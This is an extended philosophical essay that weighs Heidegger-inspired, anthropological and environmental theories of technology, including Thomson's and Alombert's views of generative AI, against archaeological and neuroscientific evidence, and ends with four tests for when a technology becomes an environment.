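Iain Thomson's *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the account to systems such as ChatGPT, beginning with the public alarm about them. Heidegger distinguishes fear, which has an object such as an approaching bear, from anxiety, which has no object and reflects a sense of no longer being at home in the world. Thomson asks whether the alarm about technology might be anxiety of this kind, and so might reveal something. Signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause gave interviewers reasons ranging from copyright and lost jobs to the end of humanity. This range would fit Thomson's idea, but it also fits the simpler explanation that thousands of people had different fears, several of them quite definite.

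Thomson doubts that a pause could hold even if most people wanted one. He compares the letter, which had nearly 35,000 signatures, to a petition that the physicist Leo Szilard and other atomic scientists addressed to President Truman in 1945. That petition had fewer than seventy signatures, the military classified it as secret, and Truman probably never saw it. But Thomson's other examples are more encouraging than his conclusion. He credits generations of activists with the broad consensus against using nuclear weapons, although governments went on developing them. He also reports that nineteen countries imposed a moratorium on all gene editing of embryos after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018.

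Thomson's account of generative AI draws on *Dasein*, Heidegger's term for the kind of being that humans have. The word literally means "being-there", and the *Da* is the "there" (Thomson prefers "here") of a world in which things matter to somebody. Thomson describes generative AI as a paradoxical *Dasein* without any *Da*, and so not really a *Dasein* at all. He thinks a language model, like a chair, cannot care about a person who cares about it. When users get fluent answers with nobody behind them, some project a mind onto the program.

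A language model can write correct sentences about the hammers in the workshop, but it is not trying to be anything. Thomson connects this lack with the way chatbots make up facts to fill gaps in their knowledge. The connection is loose, since people who care a great deal about things also make up facts. Thomson was writing about the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. Later AI agents use software tools, so if he is right that they have no world, much skilled work with equipment can be done without one.

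Early AI researchers tried to write down the rules that skilled people supposedly follow. Dreyfus, drawing on Heidegger's example of the hammer, argued that skilled people mostly follow no such rules. Thomson credits this criticism with inspiring later programmers to build systems that learn. That may overstate Dreyfus's influence, because research on neural networks had begun before he published the criticism.

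One of Thomson's cases shows what the idea of enframing adds to more familiar complaints about AI. A program for screening job applications gave extra points to CVs that mentioned baseball and took points off for softball, because it had learned from the records of a company that favoured men. An engineer could correct this discrimination, but the program would still present each applicant as a bundle of features that predict output. A follower of Heidegger would object to that too, however accurate the program became. The same objection applies to training data. In Heidegger's example, timber became newsprint. AI companies now collect the newspapers, along with letters, recipes and poems, for the patterns that a model can extract.

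### Releasement

Thomson thinks that OpenAI's aim of safely building a superintelligence to solve humanity's problems is a religious hope in technical form, and he recalls Heidegger's warning that people should not try to manufacture their own gods. Heidegger's answer was *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, a word with a long history among German mystics. He explained it in a 1955 speech in Messkirch, his home town. He said it would be foolish to attack technology blindly, and that people can use technical devices while keeping enough distance to let go of them at any time. They can accept the use of these devices but refuse to let them warp human nature. He contrasted *calculative* thinking, which works out the best means to a result, with *meditative* thinking, which considers what a thing means, and he thought people need both.

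A teacher who practised releasement might let a chatbot draft exercises but go on reading her pupils' essays herself. A merely cautious teacher would read them only until the software could mark well. The first teacher regards reading them as part of knowing her pupils, so a better program would not change her mind. A city council could similarly decide not to rank families by their predicted risk of neglecting a child, even if the predictions were good, because it does not want its social workers to see a family first as a score. The drawback is that an accurate prediction might have saved a child.

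Heidegger's idea of releasement includes no rule for where to draw the line, so two equally thoughtful teachers could disagree about the essays. He would not see this as a fault, since a rule would turn meditative thinking back into calculation. A more serious difficulty is that releasement is an attitude, while many people have to use technology as a condition of their job. The forester could achieve perfect inner distance and still have to deliver the timber. He could do otherwise only if somebody changed his contract, the law or the market, and Heidegger says almost nothing about how to do that.

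### Technology or technologies

The American philosopher Don Ihde objects that Heidegger writes about Technology as a single thing and neglects particular technologies. According to Blok, Ihde accepts the diagnosis for gigantic installations such as power plants but denies that it holds for all other technologies. Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in *What Things Do* (2005) that Heidegger looks for the conditions that made each technology possible and then treats those conditions as the technology itself. Both objections concern Heidegger's generalization from cases like the power plant on the Rhine to all modern technology. A hearing aid, for example, is modern technology, but a grandfather who puts it in to hear his granddaughter is not turning her voice into standing reserve.

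Blok replies to Ihde that Heidegger's diagnosis starts from how things as a whole appear and does not generalise from particular devices. This agrees with Heidegger's statement that enframing is not a class to which machines belong, and on this reading the hearing aid is not a counterexample. But if no device can count against the thesis, then the Rhine power station cannot count in its favour either, and Heidegger's readers have little besides his examples by which to judge it.

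Andrew Feenberg, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), complains that at Heidegger's level of abstraction one cannot distinguish electricity from atom bombs, or farming from the Holocaust. The second pair comes from Heidegger himself, who said in a 1949 lecture, an early version of the essay, that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. The published essay keeps the remark about agriculture but drops the comparison. Heidegger had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, his later writings contain no full and unambiguous repudiation of Nazism. A defender can rightly say that two things may be alike in how they treat the world and still differ enormously in guilt, but the essay provides no way to describe that difference.

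Feenberg also objects that Heidegger leaves no room for redesign. Heidegger asks people to change their attitude to the machines, whereas Feenberg wants users and citizens to have a say in how engineers build them. This challenges the claim that deliberate effort cannot change enframing. One test case is the fish pass that opened in 2000 at the Iffezheim power station, on the upper Rhine, so that salmon and other migrating fish could get past the dam. Its builders had to consider the river as a place where fish live as well as a source of water pressure. A strict Heideggerian could answer that the salmon have become a managed stock, which biologists count as it swims by. This reply has some merit, but if counting the fish is enough to make them standing reserve, almost anything people could do for a river would be open to the same objection.

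Feenberg calls the underlying fault essentialism, the belief that technology has one fixed nature. Thomson's description of technology as a *historical* mode of disclosure answers part of the charge, because on that reading enframing belongs to a particular age and could end. It does not answer the complaint that, within that age, Heidegger finds the same essence in a bomb and a tractor.

Blok agrees with Heidegger that the way the world as a whole appears can change, but disagrees about where the change comes from. Heidegger admits that modern physics arose in the seventeenth century and machine technology only in the second half of the eighteenth, but he maintains that the essence of modern technology came first in a deeper sense and only became visible last. No date could refute this claim. Blok instead starts from a concrete invention, James Watt's steam engine. A waterwheel works only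 beside water, whereas a steam engine can work wherever people can bring coal. Blok argues that after its invention, things in general began to appear as mobile energy on its way to becoming something else. Coal turns water into steam, a worker turns clay into bricks, and the bricks become a factory for larger engines. Blok calls this the world as "converted converter".

His best evidence is thermodynamics, which began with attempts to make steam engines more efficient and grew into a theory that scientists now apply to the whole Earth. In this case people built the machine before they came to a new understanding of nature. He also uses thermodynamics to argue against the idea of standing reserve. Every conversion of energy loses some useful energy, so resources are always running down rather than standing ready.

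Blok thinks that the engine and the new world depend on each other, though he does not go as far as saying that the engine caused that world. In his view, nobody could have invented the engine, or wanted it, unless things already appeared as convertible energy. The history does not support this. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and its buyers needed only to want a dry mine. Blok also counts the steam digester among the inventions that followed from the steam engine, although Denis Papin had demonstrated it in 1679. A causal account would be simpler. People adopted engines for local reasons, and living with them for a century changed how they thought about nature.

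On either account, the new way of seeing lasts only while people go on building, buying and improving engines. Blok emphasises this repetition and so gives human decisions a larger role than Heidegger's essay does. He leaves patents and commercial and military interests out of his analysis, but grants that they can speed up or block a technology.

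## Technology as part of what makes us human

The people who built Blok's steam engine already had hands, brains and speech like ours, but nobody can say that of the people who made the first stone tools. Several twentieth-century thinkers concluded that no complete human being existed before tools did, and that bodies, minds and tools developed together. This is the anthropological version of the constitutive claim. It covers the whole history of the species, whereas Heidegger's enframing concerns how things appear in one age, so fossils and brain scans can be evidence for or against it.

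### Gehlen, Leroi-Gourhan and Simondon

In *Man* (1940), the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen described humans as *deficient beings*, developing an idea of the eighteenth-century writer Johann Gottfried Herder. People have no fur, claws or fangs, their instincts are weak, and their children stay helpless for years. According to Gehlen, they survive because technology replaces the missing organs, while customs and institutions make up for the weak instincts.

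Gehlen may have the order of deficiency and technology wrong. The deficiencies he lists are those of a body that has evolved with tools for a very long time. An ape with small teeth and no knife or fire would probably have starved before inventing either. Teeth more likely shrank after tools and cooking had reduced the need to chew, in which case the deficiency is partly a result of technology.

In *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65), the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan argued that walking upright freed the hands to hold things, and that capable hands in turn freed the mouth from grasping and made it available for speech. He thought tools and language developed together. He used the word *exteriorisation* for the long process by which people move the body's functions into objects. A stone chopper does some of the work of teeth, an engine does the work of muscles, and a library does some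 of the work of memory.

In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon observed that each part of an early engine does one job, whereas in later engines one part often does several. The fins on an air-cooled cylinder, for example, shed heat and stiffen the metal. Simondon called this development *concretisation*. It suggests that engineers follow possibilities in the machine as well as their own plans. But as the French philosopher Anne Alombert recalls in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, he dismissed the robot as a myth in which people credit a machine with a soul and forget that they designed it and use it.

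### Stiegler and the fault of Epimetheus

Bernard Stiegler's *Technics and Time, 1* (1998; first published in French in 1994) draws on all these lines of thought except Gehlen's, which it resembles. *Technics* is his word for tools, skills and records. Daniel Ross (2020), in *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler, Technics and Time, 1*, gives the book's thesis as follows: technics forms the horizon of human existence, and philosophers have always suppressed this fact. Stiegler traces the neglect to the ancient Greeks. Aristotle held that a natural thing has the source of its movement in itself, as a tree does when it grows, and that a manufactured thing such as a bed does not. If that is the whole difference, the only question to ask about a bed is what it is for, which leaves philosophers with the instrumental view.

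Stiegler takes his alternative from a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*. The gods tell two brothers, Prometheus (roughly "forethought") and Epimetheus ("afterthought"), to equip the mortal creatures. Epimetheus asks to do the job alone. He gives speed to the weak animals and wings or burrows to the small ones, so that no species will die out. He then finds he has nothing left for humans, who are naked, barefoot and unarmed. Prometheus comes to inspect the work on the day humans are due to emerge from the earth. He steals fire and skill in the crafts from the gods Hephaestus and Athena and gives them to humans.

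Gehlen's theory fits this story well, but Stiegler wants it to support a stronger claim. On his reading, humans had no original nature that technology later changed or spoiled. At their origin there was only a lack, which he calls a *défaut d'origine* (the French *défaut* means both a lack and a flaw). Plato's version helps him in one respect, since Prometheus steals fire before humans reach daylight, and so they never spend a day without it. But the gods have already formed human bodies by then, and Epimetheus could not have forgotten humans if they didn't exist. Michael Lewis's *Of a mythical philosophical anthropology* credits Stiegler with showing that this kind of account can only be a myth. If so, the myth can illustrate the claim, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

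In the story, humans soon have houses, shoes and bread, but not yet the political art of living together, which Zeus has kept for himself. Stiegler thinks they need this art because they come into the world unfinished and depend on what they make.

### Memory outside the body

Stiegler distinguishes three kinds of memory. An animal inherits genetic memory from its parents and builds up individual memory in its nervous system during its life. Stiegler calls the individual kind *epigenetic*, using the word more broadly than biologists who study chemical marks on DNA. People keep the third kind, which he calls *epiphylogenetic*, in tools and language. What a fox learns about avoiding traps is lost when it dies, but a stone-worker leaves behind a hand axe, and somebody who never met her can tell from its shape what it cuts and roughly how she struck it. Through such objects, people can inherit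 a past that they did not live through.

Stiegler draws the line between humans and other animals too sharply. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and archaeologists in Ivory Coast have dug up stones that chimpanzees used for this more than four thousand years ago. Humans differ mainly in how much they accumulate and improve their techniques, which is an enormous difference but apparently one of degree.

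Stiegler also argues that the human being and the tool invent each other. Knapping flint requires a certain kind of brain. But once a group lives by knapped flint, its better knappers are more likely to survive and have children, whose brains make better knapping possible. He calls this *artificial selection* and stresses that it doesn't require children to inherit skills their parents learned. He criticises Leroi-Gourhan for describing early toolmaking as half instinctive and then introducing a separate, later symbolic intelligence that brings an awareness of death. Stiegler thinks this again assumes that the human being appeared complete, only at a later date.

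Artificial selection of this kind certainly happens. Gene variants that let adults digest milk became common among cattle-keeping peoples within the last ten thousand years. The example also weakens Stiegler's claim that one can never determine whether the brain made the flint possible or the flint made the brain possible. Archaeologists can often establish which change came first, and in this case herding came before the spread of the gene variants.

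The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk reached a similar view independently. Marco Pavanini (2024) compares the two in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*. Sloterdijk describes human evolution as self-domestication. Sheep that have lived behind fences for many generations would do badly in the wild. Early humans also lived in a sheltered setting, but one they had built themselves, with fires and huts against the cold and stones to throw at predators. Those who did well inside it left more descendants.

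Pavanini uses this account against Don Ihde, who tried to imagine humans without technology in a peaceful garden, living on fish and nuts. Pavanini asks how they would catch the fish and crack the nuts. This objection is not decisive, because people can catch trout by hand. His stronger objection is that without a long history of tools and cooking, the people in the garden would have different hands, jaws and digestive systems from ours. Ihde's imagined people therefore still have bodies that technology helped to produce.

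### Tools older than the genus Homo

When Stiegler published his book, the oldest known stone tools were about two and a half million years old. *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (Sonia Harmand, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) reported a much older set. The makers used some stones for pounding and struck sharp flakes off others. Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya* dates the beginning of *Homo*, the genus that includes living people, to around 2.8 million years ago. On these dates, the tools are half a million years older than the genus.

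Other accounts give a gap of 700,000 years, which Harmand and colleagues measure from the Lomekwi tools to the Oldowan, previously the earliest known toolmaking tradition. Archaeology's *Earliest Stone Tools* (2016) gives the same figure for the gap between the Lomekwi tools and *Homo habilis*, which it treats as the first human species. It also mentions fossils of a small-brained human relative, *Kenyanthropus platyops*, found nearby in 1999. The fossils are about as old as the tools, but that doesn't prove that this species made them.

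The dates are open to challenge. The archaeologists Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo and Luis Alcalá questioned in 2016 whether the tools came from the dated layer. The discovery of an older *Homo* fossil could also narrow the gap, and the date assigned to the start of the genus depends partly on how specialists classify jaws and teeth.

If the dates are right, the first stone tools are older than any creature a biologist would classify as *Homo*. This is good evidence against the idea that humans came first and tools later. It supports Stiegler's claim that humans and tools arose together less well, because he must either call the Lomekwi toolmakers human, which makes the claim true by definition, or admit that a creature may make tools for hundreds of thousands of years without being human.

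To argue that tools drove the later growth of the brain, Pavanini relies on the philosopher Kim Sterelny and the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, because the order of events doesn't show it. Sterelny describes several conditions that all had to be met before stone-knapping could become established. Pavanini adds that beginners would injure their fingers and spoil good stone, but that skilled knappers would have an advantage once the habit was widespread. Wrangham argues that people can no longer live on raw food alone. Researchers still dispute when our ancestors began to cook, but this dependence on cooked food suggests that a technique has changed human digestion.

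### Remedy and poison

Much of Stiegler's later work concerns what technology does to people within a lifetime. He starts from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as a remedy for forgetfulness. The king replies that writing will make people more forgetful, because those who can look things up will stop exercising their memories, and that they will repeat what they have not understood. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both a remedy and a poison. Stiegler, following his teacher Jacques Derrida, applies the word to technology in general, because anything that extends an ability can also weaken it.

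In this general form the idea is hard to refute, since every effect of a technology will count as one or the other. It becomes useful when somebody specifies which ability is at risk and under what conditions, as Alombert does for generative AI. She finds three dangers in Plato's text. People may lose their memory, culture may stop developing because people only repeat what they have read, and the sophists, who sold persuasive speeches, may gain power over their listeners. With a system like ChatGPT, she argues, people hand over the act of expression as well as memory. Somebody who writes a letter makes it her own by drawing on her experience and imagining its reader, whereas a language model draws on the writing of millions of strangers.

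Alombert goes too far when she writes that such systems always predict what is most likely and so eliminate everything new. Chatbots normally choose with some randomness among several likely continuations, and users can ask them for something odd. Her more modest worry could still be right. If millions of people let similar systems draft their letters, the letters may become more alike, even if none is dull on its own. Companies may then train new models on this text and strengthen the effect.

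She blames the harm on a few large companies and their business models, not on the technology itself. She contrasts ChatGPT with Wikipedia, whose contributors argue in public and can correct one another. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, a three-way conversation (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), Alombert again says that algorithmic technology can be a remedy or a poison, but that generative AI as the large companies now deploy it rests on an intrinsically toxic model.

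### What learning to read does to the brain

Neuroscientists can now observe some of the effects of writing, the technology that worried Thamus. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Stanislas Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school and learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school and learned to read as children. Eleven of those 31 had social and economic backgrounds like those of the non-readers.

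The late learners made the study unusually informative, because most earlier brain-imaging studies had compared people who went to school with people who did not. Nobody could tell whether a difference came from reading or from everything else that happens at school. Dehaene and colleagues measured how fast each person read, then recorded brain activity while the participants listened to speech and looked at letter strings, faces, houses, tools and chequerboards.

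The better people read, the more strongly a small area at the lower left of the brain responded to writing. In readers, written sentences also activated most of the network that handles speech. Readers' brains also responded differently in tasks that involve no text. An area that processes the sounds of speech responded about twice as strongly in readers as in non-readers. The earliest stage of visual processing responded more strongly in readers to horizontal chequerboards, which lie in the direction of a line of print. Nearly all these effects also appeared in the people who had learned to read as adults.

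There was also weak evidence that learning to read may have a drawback. The brain area that responds to writing responded less to faces in readers than in non-readers with a similar background. Across all 63 participants the trend was weak, and it seemed to depend on learning to read in childhood. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that good readers might become worse at recognising faces, but they did not test this. They also found that some stronger responses to faces and houses were related to whether people lived in a city or in the country, not to how well they read. Because the study included only ten non-readers, such differences are easy to mistake for effects of literacy.

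Later research casts doubt on the idea that learning to read impairs other visual functions. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, found that reading reuses the visual system without damaging it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, the areas for faces, houses and tools neither moved nor shrank. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes a randomised trial in which some five-year-olds learned reading skills and others practised spoken language. The two kinds of teaching changed the children's visual responses in different ways, but there was no clear trade-off between responses to words and responses to other things. Because the children were assigned at random, the trial is also better evidence of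 causation than a comparison of adults who had led different lives.

These studies show that a technology can reorganise a person's brain in a few years, even in middle age. None of them measured whether readers remember less, so Thamus could still be right about memory.

They don't show that writing has shaped human evolution, though Pavanini suggests something like this when he writes that books gave selective advantages which changed our neural networks. In a review of the research, Dehaene and Laurent Cohen point out that writing is too recent to have had this effect, and that until the last century too few people could read. Every child still starts out unable to read and learns by putting older parts of the visual system to a new use. The ten adults who never learned to read were no less human for it, and they followed spoken instructions in the scanner as well as everyone else.

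### Otto's notebook

Writing caused the changes in these readers' brains. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that writing can also be *part* of a mind.

In Clark and Chalmers' thought experiment, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he needs to know. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and sets off too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook, because the note does for him what memory does for her. On their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it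 happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every useful object as part of the mind. A library that Otto visits twice a year would not qualify. His notebook does because he always has it with him, finds information in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that being coupled to a thing does not make it part of the mind. They joked about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also found differences between Otto's notes and Inga's memory. People who learn a list tend to recall its beginning and end better than its middle, but a notebook has no such pattern. Ink marks have a meaning only because people have agreed on one, whereas Adams and Aizawa think thoughts have meaning without such agreement.

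Clark answered that his argument had never relied on coupling alone, but on the role the notebook plays in what Otto does, and that a role can be the same even if the details differ. The two sides disagree about what memory is, and so about how much the details matter. But Adams and Aizawa are clearly right that coupling alone does not make one thing part of another. Supporters of the anthropological claim tend to make a similar inference when they show that humans could not have evolved or survived without tools and conclude that tools are part of what a human being is. Our ancestors also evolved in response to predators and grassland, which are not part of what a human being is.

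### What the evidence supports, and what it says about AI

The evidence supports the causal claim that tools, cooking and herding helped to shape the human body. It also supports the constitutive claim that technology is part of the human world insofar as it is part of particular abilities and practices. Nobody can read without something written, and modern astronomy consists partly of telescopes and records. An astronomer without them would be doing a different activity rather than a worse version of the same one.

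The evidence does not show that technology is part of what makes each person human. A newborn baby is human but has never used a tool. Pavanini could reply that he is talking about a form of life, since the baby survives only because adults have clothes, shelter and cooked food. The baby does need these things, and no known people has ever lived without technology. But this shows how much humans depend on technology, and Adams and Aizawa's objection applies to dependence too.

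Alombert says that intelligence has always been artificial, from knapped flint to ChatGPT. This is a good answer to people who imagine human and machine intelligence as separate rivals, but because it applies to all technology, it can't by itself explain what is new about AI. For that, she has to add that programs can now produce text that serves as an instruction for other programs, which produce more text, without anyone interpreting it.

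Pavanini draws a different lesson. Sigmund Freud said that Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis had each wounded human pride, and the physicist and philosopher Gerhard Vollmer later added computers to the list. Pavanini argues that our abilities were never separate from technology, and that AI can humiliate us only if we think they once were. This may comfort somebody whose pride rests on belonging to a uniquely intelligent species, but it will do less for a translator who has always known that her skill depends on dictionaries and now sees a program do in seconds what took her a week. Where an ability came from doesn't settle how much it matters to be good at it. Pavanini also concludes that societies should judge technologies case by case, so even on his view, the general claim about our abilities does little to settle how to judge any one technology.

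The evolutionary evidence has hardly any bearing on AI, because selection works over many generations and chatbots have been in wide use for less than four years. The literacy research is a better guide because it suggests that AI could change people's abilities within their own lifetimes, for better or worse. In the 2026 conversation, Philippe Lemoine says that nearly three thousand years passed between the invention of writing and Socrates' questions about it, while people have had to ask about AI almost at once. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Greeks had used their alphabet for only about four centuries by then, but that is still much longer than people have had to get used to AI.

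Alombert cites a preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, and concludes that those who delegate expression become unable to do without the tool. The experiment had 54 participants and lasted about four months, so it cannot show that anyone permanently lost an ability. A study as informative as the one on literacy would have to compare people who learned to write without chatbots with people who have always written with them. Most people in the second group are still in primary school.

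## Technology as surroundings

Children who start school this year will not remember a world without chatbots, and people tend to treat whatever was there before them as part of the world, not as a product. The environment thesis builds on this experience. It holds that people live in technology, in the sense that some technologies affect them more as a climate does than as a plough does. A farmer can judge her plough by how well it turns the soil, and she can sell it. The climate limits what she can grow whether or not she thinks about it, and she has to adapt. The thesis goes beyond the claim that tools shaped human bodies and brains, because it concerns how people live now, including people who never use the technology in question.

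### Ellul's three milieus

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul turned this idea into a theory of history. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul (1981) defines a milieu as the place where people live, which provides their means of survival and also puts them in danger. Living things never fit their milieu completely, so they have to keep changing.

Ellul thinks people have had three milieus. The first, in prehistory, was nature, which fed people but also threatened them with poison, wild animals and shortages. About seven thousand years ago, organised society came between people and nature. It protected them from many natural dangers but also introduced war. Since around 1945, technique has come between people and both older milieus. Ellul uses "technique" for any method people choose for its efficiency, so the word covers a runner's training schedule and an advertising campaign as well as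 an engine. His main example of the technical milieu is the city, where almost nothing is alive except the people. Earthquakes and dictatorships still occur, but he considers them secondary to the problems technique creates.

Ellul's history is doubtful at each stage. The stone tools from Lomekwi are probably older than the genus *Homo*, so human beings probably never faced nature without tools. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population within a few years, far more than any European war of the period, which counts against Ellul's claim that in the age of society epidemics mattered less than the dangers society itself created. He also considers the question of whether a country should be democratic obsolete, yet people risked their lives to get from East Germany to West Germany, although the two had much the same kinds of factories and cars.

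Ellul's definition of a milieu doesn't depend on this history. He defines it as something people need and must protect themselves from at the same time, which makes it more than a large number of machines. In a passage reproduced in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, he adds that people must define themselves in relation to technique, which brings his view close to the constitutive claim.

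Ellul's best example is a man who says he is free because he can switch off his television. His colleagues will discuss the programme tomorrow, and he doesn't want to be left out. He also gets some of the information he needs for his job from television. His work is dull and repetitive, and in the evening he has little else to relax with. Ellul exaggerates when he concludes that the man is not free at all, since missing a programme would only leave him out of a few minutes of conversation. But the example shows that how much a person loses by giving something up depends on how many other people keep it. Ellul became less pessimistic after the revolts of 1968, which he took as evidence that technique had not fully conditioned people. He also held that technique develops by its own laws, but his account of the milieu can be true even if that is false.

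### Media ecology and the infosphere

The Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan was more interested in why people fail to notice their surroundings. In Playboy's *Marshall McLuhan Interview* (1969), he counted any technology that extends the body or the senses as a medium, from clothing to the computer. He thought the nervous system numbs whatever a medium extends, so people are as unaware of the medium's effects as a fish is of water. They see an environment clearly only after another has replaced it. He therefore dismissed the view that what matters is how people use a medium. He thought having television at all changed people far more than any programme did.

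McLuhan's claim about numbing is speculative, and it is hard to test because he could count anyone who notices no effect as numb. People also notice some new media quickly. US senators were holding hearings on television and juvenile delinquency by the mid-1950s, when many American families had only just bought a set. *A Media Ecology Review* (Strate, 2004) quotes McLuhan's statement that television is imperceptible "like all environments", which can hardly be true if senators were already investigating its effects. The weaker claim that people overlook a medium while it works is more plausible, and it is close to what Heidegger wrote about tools, which people overlook until they break.

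Neil Postman, an American critic of education and television, introduced the term *media ecology* in 1968 for the study of media as environments. He often compared a medium to the substance in a Petri dish, in which a culture grows. In a passage quoted in Rogers State University's notes on his work, he describes a technology as merely a machine and a medium as the social and intellectual environment that the machine creates. On this account, a television set can be an ordinary appliance even though television, with its advertising and election campaigns, is an environment.

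Postman (1998), in *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, argues that technological change is ecological, not additive. A drop of red dye in a beaker of clear water colours all the water rather than adding a red spot to it. Similarly, he says, the printing press produced a different Europe, not the old Europe plus a press. He also mentions a blacksmith who welcomes the car because he expects it to bring him business, though cars could ruin him even if he never bought one.

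Postman also says that new technologies leave some people unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they change everything. He says that if he had been a Jew in the sixteenth century, he would not have cared what printing did for Luther. This is a poor example because printing changed Jewish life too. Daniel Bomberg printed the first complete Talmud in Venice in the 1520s, and students still use his page numbers. Postman's comparison of technology to dye is also misleading in one respect, because dye spreads without anyone's help, whereas laws and prices affect where a technology goes. He says that Americans would find limiting television to certain hours as ridiculous as changing the time of sunrise, but Iceland's state broadcaster showed nothing on Thursdays until 1987.

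The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi applies the idea of an environment to information, and calls these surroundings the *infosphere*. In 2007 he predicted that the threshold between online and offline would soon disappear in information societies, and that people would become "inforgs", or connected informational organisms. According to The Living Library's summary of his later book, *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the personas people adopt on social media feed into their "real" lives. Floridi also asks in the book whether technologies will quietly force people to adjust to them because nothing else works as well, or at all. A bank that closes its branches, for instance, puts pressure on customers to buy a smartphone without requiring it, since those without one may have to take a bus to the next town to see a cashier.

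Floridi's prediction has come partly true, since many people now carry a connected phone all day. But people can still separate online from offline life where they want to, as schools do when they lock pupils' phones away in the morning. The infosphere also includes so much, from bank records to family photographs, that we learn little about AI in particular by placing it there.

### The technosphere and its parts

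In *Technosphere*, the geologist Peter Haff (2023) treats the world's people and technological artefacts as one physical system, an interlinked network he calls the technosphere. It includes farmland, armies, artworks and political parties as well as computers, and he places it alongside the atmosphere and the biosphere. He considers people parts of the technosphere who helped to create it but are not its sole architects.

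*Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) gives six rules for this system. They are easier to understand using a railway as an example.

- *Inaccessibility*: large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence their human parts. The railway reaches a passenger only through things such as a ticket barrier or a guard.
- *Impotence*: most people cannot significantly influence a large technological system. If the passenger stops travelling, the trains still run.
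- *Control*: a person cannot control a system that has more possible behaviours than that person has.
- *Reciprocity*: a person can interact directly only with systems of roughly human size. The passenger can argue with the guard but not with the timetable as a whole.
- *Performance*: most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere going.
- *Provision*: the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and function.

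By 2023 Haff had made the rule of provision harsher. In the later version, a system acts to make sure its parts do their work, and it may compel or reward them as well as support them.

The rule of control bears most directly on whether people can steer technology. Here Haff cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who showed that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose a system faces 12 possible disturbances, and any one response gives a different result for each of them. A controller with three responses cannot reduce the number of possible results below four (12 ÷ 3), and it needs 12 responses to guarantee a single result. Haff observes that the technosphere keeps running although nobody understands its dynamics. He infers that it probably has more modes of behaviour than anyone trying to control it knows about or can regulate, and that it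 is therefore largely beyond human control.

Ashby's result is sound, but it supports less than Haff needs. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, yet it keeps a room comfortable through every kind of cold weather because many disturbances call for the same response and the people in the room don't mind a half-degree difference. Controlling a system means controlling the behaviour that matters to somebody, which may be a small part of what the system can do. The rule of control also concerns a single person, whereas people usually control large systems together. No air traffic controller could keep track of every plane in the sky, but thousands of controllers, each responsible for one sector, keep the planes apart.

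Haff's own advice also assumes some control. He suggests that people accept rising energy use in return for directing the energy towards medicine or removing carbon from the air, which requires somebody who can direct it.

Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) makes the political objection that Haff's description of human work and its products as the metabolism of a planetary system makes them look natural and hides the violence involved in producing waste. If a factory's waste ends up beside a poor village, somebody chose the site and somebody else failed to stop them. A physical description doesn't rule out a political one, as a defender of Haff could reply, but people who read only the physical description would not learn whom to hold responsible.

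### What a figure for mass leaves out

A well-known measurement seems to confirm that technology now surrounds people as nature once did. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated the mass of all the solid objects that people have made and still use, and compared it with the dry mass of everything alive, about 1.1 trillion tonnes. The human-made mass was 3% of the living mass in 1900 and has recently doubled about every 20 years. They estimated that it would overtake the living mass in 2020, give or take six years, or in 2037, give or take ten years, if the water in living things is included.

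The total measures how much people build, and Elhacham and colleagues call the comparison symbolic as well as quantitative. Most of the human-made mass is concrete and loose material such as gravel. Writing and software weigh almost nothing, although people depend on both. The study counts wheat fields and cattle as living mass, whereas Haff includes them in the technosphere. It also estimates that humans make up about 0.01% of living mass, which suggests that mass is a poor measure of influence. A global total also doesn't show whether anyone could do without these objects or has lost control of them.

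### Four tests of an environment

The theories suggest better tests than weight. A technology is an environment for a group of people to the extent that:

1. they cannot avoid it at reasonable cost;
2. it goes unnoticed in normal use;
3. it changes the options of people who do not use it;
4. it offers no position outside it.

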